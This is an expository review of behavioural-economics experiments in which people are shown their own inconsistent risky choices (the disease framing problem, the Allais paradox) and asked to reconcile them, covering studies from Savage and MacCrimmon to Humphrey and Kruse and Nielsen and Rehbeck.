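# How people resolve their own inconsistent choices when shown them

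## Inconsistent choices and how studies confront people with them

People often reverse their choice when the same decision is described differently. Psychologists and economists have documented these reversals for decades, frequently by giving each description to a different group. Far fewer studies collect both answers from the same person and record what that person wants to choose after seeing them side by side. In a confrontation, people see their own conflicting choices and can change any, all or none of them. The reconciled choice is their resulting answer, whether changed or kept.

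What people do at that point bears on an old dispute. A choice that breaks a rule of consistency may be an error, like a slip in addition, which the person would take back on noticing it. Or it may express a considered view, in which case the problem is with the rule, at least for that person. The original choices alone do not show which it is. The answer also matters for policy. *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes much of the advice that economists draw from psychology as aiming to protect people from what they would themselves call errors. Such advice requires finding out which choices people would call errors.

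### The disease problem

The best-known reversal comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to combat it. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and another read descriptions in terms of lives lost.

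| Wording | Sure option | Risky option | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that no one is | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two sure options have the same result. The two risky options are also equivalent, since each has a one-third chance that everyone lives and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. Each wording is a frame, which is one of several descriptions of a decision that is the same by some stated standard. Here the standard is who lives or dies, and with what probability.

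Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shift to the starting point each wording suggests. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths and counting gains, while "die" suggests starting from no deaths and counting losses. People tend to be cautious about gains but to gamble to avoid a loss.

Each person in this experiment saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would take the sure option under both wordings, which leaves at least 50% who would take it under the first and gamble under the second. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that the reversal persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Later experiments examined this finding in more detail.

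### The Allais problem

The second standard example is older, concerns money, and challenges expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the person wants it. The value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and a rational person takes the gamble with the higher value. The theory rests on axioms, which are general rules of consistent choice. Under one of these axioms, transitivity, a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

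The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break the theory. Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the second edition of a book from 1954, restates it in dollars. In the first situation the options are:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second they are:

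- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. In this choice, known as the Allais pattern, they take the safe option when it is certain and the riskier one when both are uncertain. Savage explains that when a fortune is guaranteed, the chance of a bigger one does not seem to make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing. In the second situation, he says, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the larger prize looks better.

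Neither choice is odd by itself, but the two are inconsistent with each other. Representing the percentages as 100 numbered lottery tickets, each equally likely to win, makes the inconsistency visible.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

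Gambles 1 and 3 are identical in the first two columns, as are Gambles 2 and 4. The two situations differ only in tickets 12 to 100, which pay $500,000 under either option in the first situation and nothing under either option in the second. Since these tickets don't distinguish the options in either situation, a person who ignores them faces the same choice twice and should answer consistently.

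The algebra confirms that no set of utilities fits the pattern. Write a for the utility of nothing, b for that of $500,000 and c for that of $2,500,000:

- Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means b > 0.10c + 0.89b + 0.01a, so 0.11b > 0.10c + 0.01a.
- Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means 0.10c + 0.90a > 0.11b + 0.89a, so 0.10c + 0.01a > 0.11b.

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of a, b and c. A very cautious person can consistently choose Gambles 1 and 3, and a bolder person can consistently choose Gambles 2 and 4.

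Under the sure-thing principle, which applies to the ticket table, outcomes that are the same whichever option a person chooses should not affect the choice. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a race between three horses. Suppose someone would rather have $100 if horse A wins than $100 if horse B wins. If both bets also paid $100 when horse C won, that person should still prefer the bet on A, because the addition favors neither bet. This argument doesn't depend on the horses' chances of winning.

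For lotteries with known odds, the corresponding rule is independence. Under this rule, as Mongin (2019) explains in *The Allais paradox*, a person who prefers lottery p to lottery q should also prefer a mixture of p and a third lottery r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. In the Allais problem, p pays $500,000 for certain, while q pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Each mixture gives p or q a weight of 0.11 and r the remaining 0.89. Lottery r pays $500,000 in the first situation and nothing in the second.

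Mongin also reports a weakness in the ticket table. Allais fixed only the odds, not which tickets win which prizes, and Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other assignments fit those odds equally well. If the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 are moved from 2–11 to 91–100, its odds stay the same, but crossing out the tickets on which the options agree no longer leaves two identical questions. The move makes no difference to someone who already holds that only prizes and odds matter. Independence doesn't use tickets, but here it needs its own premise, that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as a one-step lottery with the same final odds. So an experimenter who shows participants the table relies on them to accept both the principle and the way the table redraws the gambles.

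The share of people who have such a conflict varies. Across five experiments published between 1968 and 1979, Mongin finds violation rates from 27% to 61%, most of them below 45%. In a typical sample, then, only a minority of people show an Allais pattern that an experimenter can confront them with.

### Savage's change of mind

Leonard Savage, the American statistician who made the sure-thing principle an axiom, violated it himself. At a conference on risk in Paris from May 12 to 17, 1952, he presented his axioms and Allais attacked the theory built on them. Over lunch one day, Allais gave him some choices to make, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Historians infer from other evidence that these choices were the Allais problem, since the conference proceedings do not contain it and Allais wrote it up only that summer. Savage wrote in his book that when he first saw the two situations,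 he preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4.

He then redrew the gambles as tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 could make no difference in either situation, so he considered only the other eleven. He asked himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and decided he would not. That answer supported Gamble 1, which he had chosen, and Gamble 3, which he had not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, he writes that he had "corrected an error", but admits that his first preferences still attracted him. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether "error" is the right word.

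Savage could have made his choices consistent by changing either answer. If he had wanted to trade the gift for the gamble, the same table would have led him to keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1.

Savage also wrote that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, still holds two preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle must abandon or modify the principle. Allais thought that sensible people would do so. On Mongin's reading, Allais meant the problem as an argument about what a rational person may choose, not merely as a prediction of how people behave. His first reason was that a very prudent person can value certainty for its own sake, and only Gamble 1 offers it. His second, more general reason was that the chances in a lottery should be considered together, so eleven chances in 100 of winning $500,000 need not have the same value when the other 89 also pay as when they pay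 nothing.

### Two kinds of conflict

The disease problem and the Allais problem involve different sorts of inconsistency. The disease problem describes one decision in two ways, while the Allais problem presents two decisions with different odds and prizes. Only an axiom links the two Allais decisions, so someone who rejects it has no inconsistency to reconcile.

Tversky and Kahneman produced both sorts of conflict with a single set of prizes. They gave three problems to three groups and told each group that one participant in ten would play for real money:

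- A sure $30, or an 80% chance of $45. Here 78% took the sure $30.
- A two-stage game that ends with nothing 75% of the time. Those who get through receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and must pick before the game starts. Here 74% picked the $30.
- A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45. Here only 42% went for the $30.

Multiplying the probabilities across the two-stage game gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which is the same choice as in the third problem. The gap between 74% and 42% therefore comes from describing the same decision in two ways. The first problem is a different decision from the third because each chance of winning is four times as large, so the gap between 78% and 42% conflicts with expected utility theory but not with the weaker requirement that wording should not affect choices.

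This requirement is called invariance, and hardly anyone rejects it. According to Kahneman and Tversky, every analysis of rational choice includes it, whereas specialists disagree considerably about the merit of an independence-type axiom. Keeping both answers to the disease problem is therefore harder to defend than keeping both answers to the Allais problem, and the two should not count as the same evidence.

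Invariance doesn't indicate which of two inconsistent answers a person should change, but sometimes comparing the options does. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000. The most common combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When 86 other people saw these combined options with the sums already worked out, all of them chose the better one. In the disease problem, neither option is clearly better in this way, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which preference a person should abandon.

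### What a person can do when confronted

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed testing whether people's behavior is rational by confronting them with it. By his definition, as Dietrich and colleagues report it, behavior is rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analyzed. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of studies since then that try to sort axiom violations into mistakes and intentional choices. Some confront people directly with their conflicting choices. Others follow Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which participants first said which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries, and then could reconsider wherever their choices conflicted with those axioms.

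Someone who sees their own Allais pattern can respond in several ways:

- Change the first choice, from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and end up consistently bold.
- Change the second choice, from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did, and end up consistently cautious.
- Keep both choices and reject the rule.
- Keep both choices and go on accepting the rule.

In these studies, a violation is a mistake if the person gives it up after seeing it, and intentional if the person keeps it and declines to endorse the axiom. Some people keep their choices and still endorse the axiom, which fits neither label. Kahneman and Tversky describe people who reread the disease problem and still wanted to be cautious about lives saved, to gamble over lives lost, and to be consistent, but they don't say how many did so. A person can also change both choices, but that leads to Gambles 2 and 3, which violate the same axiom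 in the opposite direction.

A study that reports only how many people became consistent leaves out which choices they changed, and anyone who wants to act on the result needs to know that. Dietrich and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The person must change at least one of these choices to satisfy transitivity, but the cycle doesn't show which.

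Two things other than reflection can change people's answers in such an experiment. The first is a demand effect, in which participants change an answer because they think the experimenter wants them to. Confrontation could easily produce one, since a cooperative person who is shown two of their answers side by side and asked whether they would like to reconsider may well take the question as a hint.

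The second is instability. Some people change their answers whenever they get the chance, because they were close to indifferent or had not paid much attention. In the Allais problem, this can easily be mistaken for insight. Two of the four possible pairs of answers are consistent, so people who answered again by tossing coins would repair their violations half the time. Anyone who changes exactly one answer repairs the violation, even without understanding it.

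Placebo revisions measure this second effect. The experimenter also offers people the chance to revise consistent choices and counts how many change them anyway. Suppose 50% of people revise when they see a conflict and 20% revise when there is none. Only the remaining 30 percentage points could then be a response to the conflict. Some of those 30 points may still be a demand effect, because people get a hint that something is wrong with their choices only when they are shown a conflict.

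## Experiments that argue against the participant's own choice

Savage changed his mind about choosing Gamble 4 after reasoning it through, and he thought others would do the same. At the Paris conference he had described his axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately. An experimenter can test this prediction by finding people whose choices break the sure-thing principle, giving them Savage's argument and letting them choose again. The test is more informative if people whose choices already obey the principle also hear an argument against their choices, because otherwise a change of mind might mean only that people give way to any reasonable argument.

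Allais tested what a rational person may choose by putting his problems to decision theorists and to students at the École des Mines in Paris, whom he presumed to be rational. But being a well-known decision theorist or having passed exams doesn't guarantee a considered answer. From the late 1960s, researchers tried to get considered answers by making participants reflect during the experiment.

### Prepared answers, interviews and ratings

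In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon tested five axioms on 38 business executives, using simplified financial decisions. For the Allais problem, each executive made a pair of choices like Savage's. The executives then received two written answers, which MacCrimmon attributed to participants in a similar experiment. The reason given in one answer for choosing a consistent pair, the counterpart of Gambles 2 and 4, was a paraphrase of independence, while the reason given in the other for the Allais pattern was the value of certainty. The executives wrote down which answer they accepted and why, and they repeated the exercise with small variations. MacCrimmon then interviewed them face to face to check that they had understood and to have them weigh the competing reasons.

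During the interviews the executives moved toward accepting the axiom, and MacCrimmon gave that shift the most weight. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky later objected that the discussion had pressed the executives to accept it. An interviewer who keeps explaining a principle until an executive understands it may also be persuading them, and the executive cannot tell a clarification from a hint. Later writers have cited the study as evidence both for and against the claim that people readily see such violations as errors.

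Executives who wanted to be consistently cautious, as Savage did, also had no prepared answer to agree with, because the only consistent pair of choices offered was the bold one. MacCrimmon describes the shift but doesn't say how many executives ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted, so some may have approved of the axiom and kept breaking it.

In 1974, Herbert Moskowitz replaced the interview with a discussion among participants. They chose, read reasons for and against, discussed the problem freely, and chose again. Moskowitz also varied the format of the gambles, using tables, tree diagrams and verbal descriptions, to make the principle as clear as possible. Final choices moved toward expected utility theory, but a substantial share of participants still showed the Allais pattern. Group discussion removes the interviewer's authority, but a participant in the minority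 may feel pressure from the majority.

In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson dropped the discussion. Their 19 participants made choices across a wide range of gambles and then rated general rules of conduct from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some rules restated axioms, and others contradicted them, such as a rule in favor of taking a certain gain in some circumstances. Participants had no second round in which to change their choices, so the study only compares what they chose with which rules they approved of.

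The comparison covered two families of problems. In the first, which includes the Allais problem, two options share an outcome and the experimenter replaces it with another. In the second, called common-ratio problems, the experimenter cuts the chances of winning under both options by the same factor. For example, dividing the chances by four turns Tversky and Kahneman's choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 into a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45.

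On the common-ratio problems, only 3 of the 19 participants chose entirely in line with expected utility theory, 4 did so in part, and 12 clearly did not. Consistent with their choices, those 12 rated the certainty rule notably higher than the rules drawn from the theory. On the Allais family of problems, ten participants always chose in line with the theory, but on average they rated its rules below the certainty rule.

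A consistent pair of choices doesn't prove that the person accepts the axiom. Someone may pick Gambles 1 and 3 out of caution and never think about the tickets that pay the same. The ratings are also imperfect evidence, since their averages were above 5, which suggests that participants tended to agree with whatever rule they read. MacCrimmon and Larsson reported group averages, but separating mistaken violations from intentional ones requires comparing each person's choices with that person's opinion of the rule. Even so, they concluded that many careful and intelligent people violate some of the axioms even after reflecting on their choices, which was a change from MacCrimmon's view in 1968.

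In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Vincent Eli later matched each participant's choices with the rules that person had endorsed. Among participants whose choices agreed with their rules, more favored a rule based on certainty than one based on expected utility theory.

### Slovic and Tversky

Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment kept MacCrimmon's sequence of choices, reasons and reflection, but replaced his interview with a second round of choices. The 29 participants made hypothetical choices, and each then read one argument against the pattern they had chosen. Those with the Allais pattern read the case for the sure-thing principle from a fictional "Dr. S.", while those whose choices were consistent read the case for the Allais pattern from a fictional "Dr. A." Everyone could then reconsider.

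This arrangement is fairer than an interview in which only one side has a skilled advocate. It also shows how often each side's argument persuades people. If Savage was right that violations are errors, Dr. S should persuade many of the violators, while Dr. A should persuade few of the people who have already chosen correctly.

In the first round, 17 of the 29 participants (59%) showed the Allais pattern, and the other 12 took the safer option both times. Most people in both groups kept their original choices after the arguments, though Dr. A's argument for the Allais pattern was slightly more persuasive than Dr. S's argument against it. The pattern was again shown by 17 participants, so as many people had taken it up as had given it up. That number is a larger share of the group of 12 than of the group of 17, which fits Dr. A's small advantage.

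Slovic and Tversky used a second problem, from Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. People bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow." Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets, so by the sure-thing principle a person who prefers red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

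Both popular bets have known odds (30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow"), which makes no difference under the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, and a kind of uncertainty that they cannot. Someone who thinks this distinction matters has a reason to keep both bets, just as someone who values certainty has a reason to keep the Allais pattern.

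Participants who kept their original choices may have understood Dr. S and disagreed, or they may not have followed his argument. They may also have simply repeated themselves, since giving the same answer twice takes little effort and avoids admitting a mistake. Most people in both groups kept their choices, which suggests that some of this persistence was inertia. The sample is also very small. If 17 of 29 people show a pattern, the true share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 40% to about 75%, and only a very large difference in persuasiveness between the two doctors could be distinguished from chance.

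Slovic and Tversky's second experiment bears on the question of inertia because its participants had no earlier answer to defend. A new group of 39 people read the two arguments and rated them on a numerical scale before making their choices. The ratings tended to favor Allais's argument, but the choices clearly favored the sure-thing principle.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the first, people who had already chosen the Allais pattern mostly kept it after reading Savage's argument. In the second, people who read both arguments before choosing mostly obeyed the principle, even though they thought the argument against it was better. Perhaps choosing first commits people to their choice and makes them harder to persuade. Or perhaps reading about the tickets makes people pay attention to them when they choose, whatever they think of the argument. Slovic and Tversky drew no conclusion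 from the two results, and Tversky soon turned to studying how people behave instead of which principles they accept. Participants in the second experiment never saw conflicting choices of their own, so it can't show whether anyone regarded a violation as a mistake.

### The same test with real money

Nearly fifty years later, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 participants and real payments. They ran it online through the University of Osnabrück during the COVID-19 lockdown and published the results in 2024. Each participant made 32 choices and was paid according to one of them, picked at random at the end. Payments averaged €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

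The first 30 choices came in random order. Two of them formed an Allais problem. Humphrey and Kruse took the other 28 from well-known studies of how people depart from expected utility theory, to check whether an online session would distort behavior. It apparently didn't, since 9 of the 12 tests built from those choices reproduced the published violations.

The gambles appeared as strips of lottery tickets numbered from 1 to 100. In each of the two Allais choices, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person took. Participants therefore saw the gambles drawn Savage's way from the start, and anyone who broke the sure-thing principle did so with the irrelevant tickets in view. Slovic and Tversky, by contrast, had stated the problem in probabilities alone.

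After the 30th choice, participants saw their two Allais choices again, with a short argument. As in 1974, violators read Savage's case and consistent choosers read Allais's. The screen presented the argument as the way some economists would interpret their behavior. Participants also read that they did not have to do as the economists suggested and that there were no right or wrong answers. Then they faced the same two choices again.

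In the table, "opposite pattern" means the reverse violation, as with Gambles 2 and 3.

| First choices | Argument read | Consistent afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Opposite pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Inconsistent (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone (147 people) | | 86 | 50 | 11 |

At first, 87 participants (59%) obeyed the sure-thing principle, and 86 did after reading the arguments. Of the 60 who began with a violation, 32 (53%) became consistent after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who began consistent, 31 (36%) switched to the Allais pattern after reading Allais's argument, and another 2 switched to the opposite pattern. Participants switched much more readily than Slovic and Tversky's had, but the total barely changed because similar numbers switched in each direction.

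The type of violation did change. Before the arguments, violations were divided fairly evenly between the two directions, so this sample showed no systematic Allais pattern. This is not unusual, since across 83 experiments the pattern has tended to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical, and Humphrey and Kruse used small, real ones. After the arguments, 50 people violated the principle in Allais's direction and 11 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

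After reading Savage's argument, 32 people became consistent, 16 of whom had shown the Allais pattern and 16 the opposite one. Allais's argument, by contrast, moved people in only one direction. Counting only moves into and out of consistency, the Allais pattern lost 16 people and gained 31, while the opposite pattern lost 16 and gained 2. Humphrey and Kruse point out that a correction like Savage's can therefore help create a systematic violation, because it removes violations of the opposite kind.

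Participants were also less likely to keep the opposite pattern than the Allais pattern. At least 33 participants started with the Allais pattern, since 17 kept it and 16 gave it up for consistency, so at most 27 started with the opposite pattern. Therefore, at least 59% of those who started with the opposite pattern became consistent, compared with at most 48% of those who started with the Allais pattern.

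Humphrey and Kruse explain the difference by whether people have a reason to defend their choices. A person with the Allais pattern who reads Savage's argument can answer that certainty is worth a lower expected payoff. Nobody has proposed a comparable defense of gambling when a safe prize is on offer and then turning cautious when it is not. Lacking such a reason, people treated their choices as mistakes and corrected them. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which asked people for rules before choices, may also have lacked a good reason, which would explain why it found more correction than theirs did.

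Some people who chose the opposite pattern may instead have misread a strip of tickets or clicked carelessly, perhaps on the twentieth choice of a long series. Looking again would have been enough to correct the error, with or without Savage's argument. Either way, the violation was a mistake in the sense used here, because the person gave it up. But the correction shows that the sure-thing principle appealed to people only if they changed their choices because of it.

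### How much of the switching was persuasion

Every participant read an argument, so the experiment had no control group that simply made the two choices a second time. As a rough comparison, if people chose by tossing a coin, half would be consistent and the rest would split evenly between the Allais pattern and the opposite one.

Consistent choosers did not change their choices at random. Random changes would have split them equally between the two inconsistent patterns, but 31 moved to one and 2 to the other. Something on the screen influenced them, most likely the argument.

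The evidence for Savage's argument is weaker. After reading it, 53% of violators became consistent, which is close to the half who would have done so by choosing at random. Violators are also more likely than other people to have been unsure or inattentive the first time, since that is one way to produce a violation, and such people are the most likely to answer differently on a second try. Not all of them were choosing at random, because 17 gave exactly the Allais pattern twice. But some unknown number of the 32 who became consistent would probably have done so without reading the argument.

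The unchanged total also depends on who was in the sample. People's first choices determined which argument they read, so a sample with more violators would have had more people reading Savage's argument. If 60 of 100 people started with a violation, about the share that Slovic and Tversky found, then at Humphrey and Kruse's rates 32 of them would become consistent and about 15 of the other 40 would become inconsistent, leaving 43 violators. The two changes cancel out only if about 42% of people start with a violation, and in Osnabrück 41% did. This suggests that the two rates of persuasion are more informative than the unchanged total, although the calculation assumes that each argument would work equally well in a different sample, which may be false.

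Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that breaking the sure-thing principle can be reasonable. The clearest support comes from the 17 people (12% of the sample) who chose the Allais pattern with the tickets in front of them, read the case against it and chose it again for money. Three times as many (54) were consistent both times and unmoved by Allais. But Humphrey and Kruse recorded only choices and didn't ask whether anyone accepted the principle. A repeated violation was intentional only if the participant rejected the principle, and some participants may instead have misunderstood it, or agreed with it and chosen as before.

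Nor do the counts show how many of the 32 converts became consistently cautious, as Savage did, and how many became consistently bold.

### Later tests of the same kind

Humphrey and Kruse planned a follow-up study applying the method to common-ratio problems. Savage's argument has to work differently there, because the two choices don't share a block of tickets that someone can cross out in both. Instead, the second choice is the first with an extra stage that must be passed before it, as in Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* reports that participants in both the 2024 study and a 2025 successor often keep the choices that violate the axiom. It adds that confronting people with their own earlier choices makes their motives for a violation more prominent. That could make them more likely to stand by a choice than if they were considering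 the rule in the abstract.

Humphrey and Meickmann applied the method to choices over time in a 2022 working paper. The axiom there is stationarity, under which a preference between two dated payments should not change when both are delayed by the same amount. Someone violates it if they would take $100 today over $110 next week, but would wait for the $110 if both payments came a year later. The parallel with the Allais problem is close, since an immediate payment attracts people much as a certain one does. In the Allais problem, the safe option loses its appeal once neither option is certain.

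Humphrey and Kruse report that the results resembled their own. In 2024 they had tested only one Allais problem with one set of prizes, so the resemblance makes it less likely that their findings are peculiar to that problem and those prizes. It doesn't show that the method is sound, because a flaw in the procedure would also affect tests of other axioms.

### Were participants just being agreeable?

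Showing participants an economist's argument against their own choice may create demand effects. Nielsen and Rehbeck raise this objection to the whole approach, and prefer to show people a conflict between their own decisions rather than a conflict with an authority. Humphrey and Kruse make three points in reply.

Money gave participants one reason not to switch just to be polite, since they risked ending up with a lottery they liked less. But the risk was small, because each of the repeated choices had a 1 in 32 chance of determining the payment, and many participants probably cared little which of the two lotteries they got.

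Humphrey and Kruse also note that the two arguments were not equally effective. People who switch only to please the experimenter should do so equally often whichever argument they read, but 53% followed Savage's and 36% followed Allais's. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100 if the true rates were equal.

This shows that agreeableness is unlikely to explain all the switching, provided that the two groups were equally agreeable. But participants' own choices, rather than random assignment, determined which argument they read, and people who start with a violation may be less sure of themselves and readier to take advice. The arguments also carry different hints. Savage's readers learn that their choices don't fit together, which sounds like an error, while Allais's readers learn only that another pair of choices would be reasonable. Nor can we tell from the gap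 between the switching rates how large a demand effect the two groups share. If 30% of each group switched out of politeness, real persuasion would account for 23 points in Savage's case and 6 in Allais's, and the observed rates would be the same.

Humphrey and Kruse's remaining evidence comes from an experiment in Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis. Some participants read only an argument against their own choice, as in the later study, while others read both arguments. A demand effect should produce more switching in the first group, because someone who merely follows advice gets clear instructions from one argument but contradictory ones from two. Kruse found that the decision to switch did not depend on the treatment.

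This is the best of the three points because the treatments differ only in the feature under suspicion, but it leaves two possibilities open. First, asking participants to make the same choices again may itself suggest that a different answer is welcome, even when they have read both arguments. Second, if much of the switching came from people who were unsure what they wanted, it would be equally common in both treatments whatever the arguments were. This second explanation is unlikely for Allais's readers in the 2024 study, since 31 people moved in one direction and only 2 in the other. There is no comparable evidence against it for Savage's readers.

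Humphrey and Kruse also question whether an authority's influence should always be removed. Governments that steer people toward better decisions are authorities too, and an experiment in which an economist presents the case for consistency resembles this. If almost half of the violators keep their choices even then, a government can't assume that people who break the sure-thing principle want help in obeying it. This reasoning is sound for the people who kept their choices, since any wish to please the economist would have pushed them to change. It doesn't explain why the others changed theirs, which may have been because they understood the problem better, looked at the tickets again or wanted to be polite.

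## Experiments that ask for a rule first and then show its violation

Because Humphrey and Kruse recorded only choices, they could not tell whether the people who kept the Allais pattern rejected the sure-thing principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked participants to pick rules, and later showed them every case in which a choice broke a rule they had picked. Participants could then give up either the choice or the rule.

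### Picking rules before seeing the lotteries

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, attended sessions of about an hour and earned about $14 on average. In the first stage they read 18 rules, one at a time. Colored circles stood for lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30, but participants did not know which lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it to pick a lottery for them or to pick for themselves. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before answering.

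At the end of the experiment, a dice roll determined which one decision would count for payment. If it was a decision about a rule, the experimenters either applied the rule to real lotteries or let the participant choose. Because a rule could apply to any lotteries, the experimenters instructed participants to select only rules that would always be best for them.

Six of the rules were axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Selected its opposite |
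|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available | 83% | 12% |
| Dominance | If A offers at least as good a chance as B of reaching every prize level, and a better chance for some level, choose A | 90% | 9% |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence | Someone who prefers A to B prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C | 83% | 14% |
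| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with another shared part does not change the preference | 82% | 15% |
| Consistency | Someone who chooses A over B chooses A again when the same choice comes back | 85% | 5% |

Savage's ticket argument is closest to branch independence, because his two situations differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay under both options.

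Another six rules were control axioms, which start like the real ones but end with the opposite conclusion. The control for transitivity, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. The last six were distractors that linked unrelated lotteries, so that participants would be less likely to notice the pairs.

Participants selected the axioms in about 85% of decisions and the opposite rules, which served as controls, in about 10%, so they were not just agreeing with every rule or avoiding the work of choosing. Sixty percent selected all six axioms. The controls are less useful for ruling out a demand effect, because a participant who wants to please the experimenter will try to guess which rules an economist would approve of, and an absurd rule makes that guess easy.

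People may also decline a rule they agree with. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway saves only a little effort by selecting it. Such a person may prefer to choose for themselves.

### From the rule to the conflict

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, adapted from earlier experiments that had produced many violations. Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Participants violated axioms they had selected in 30% of the relevant choices and axioms they had not selected in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

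Dominance was both the most popular axiom and the one people broke most. Of those who selected it, 85% violated it at least once in four questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck used pairs such as this:

- Lottery A: a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19.
- Lottery B: a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19.

Lottery B is better because it offers a higher chance of at least $3, the same chance of at least $16 and a higher chance of $19. But someone who compares the lotteries line by line notices that A pays $16 on the middle line where B pays $3, and may choose A.

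In the third stage, participants saw their conflicts one at a time, with the rule and the lottery choices on the same screen. One example involves three lotteries:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10, otherwise nothing.
- Gray: a 40% chance of $6, otherwise nothing.
- White: a 20% chance of $7, otherwise nothing.

The participant in the example had selected the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This person chose black when offered all three lotteries, but gray when offered only black and gray. White has the same chance of winning as black but a smaller prize. Including it can make black look attractive, although it provides no information about whether black is better than gray.

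The screen showed which circle in the picture of the rule corresponded to each lottery, and that the rule would have led to black in the second choice. The participant could then switch the second choice to black, switch the first to gray, drop the rule, combine these changes, or change nothing. Participants read in the instructions that they could do any of these and did not have to make their choices and rules agree.

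Nielsen and Rehbeck count either switch between lotteries as changing the lotteries. They did not design the experiment to test whether revised choices were more or less cautious than the originals, so their main figures don't show which choice people gave up.

### What participants gave up

In 468 conflicts, participants' lottery choices broke an axiom they had selected. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13%, and left both as they were in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they changed both or made a change that didn't remove the conflict.

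The axioms differed a great deal. The last column shows how often people changed their lottery choices to fit a control axiom they had selected.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lotteries | Dropped axiom | Left both | Changed lotteries to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
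| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

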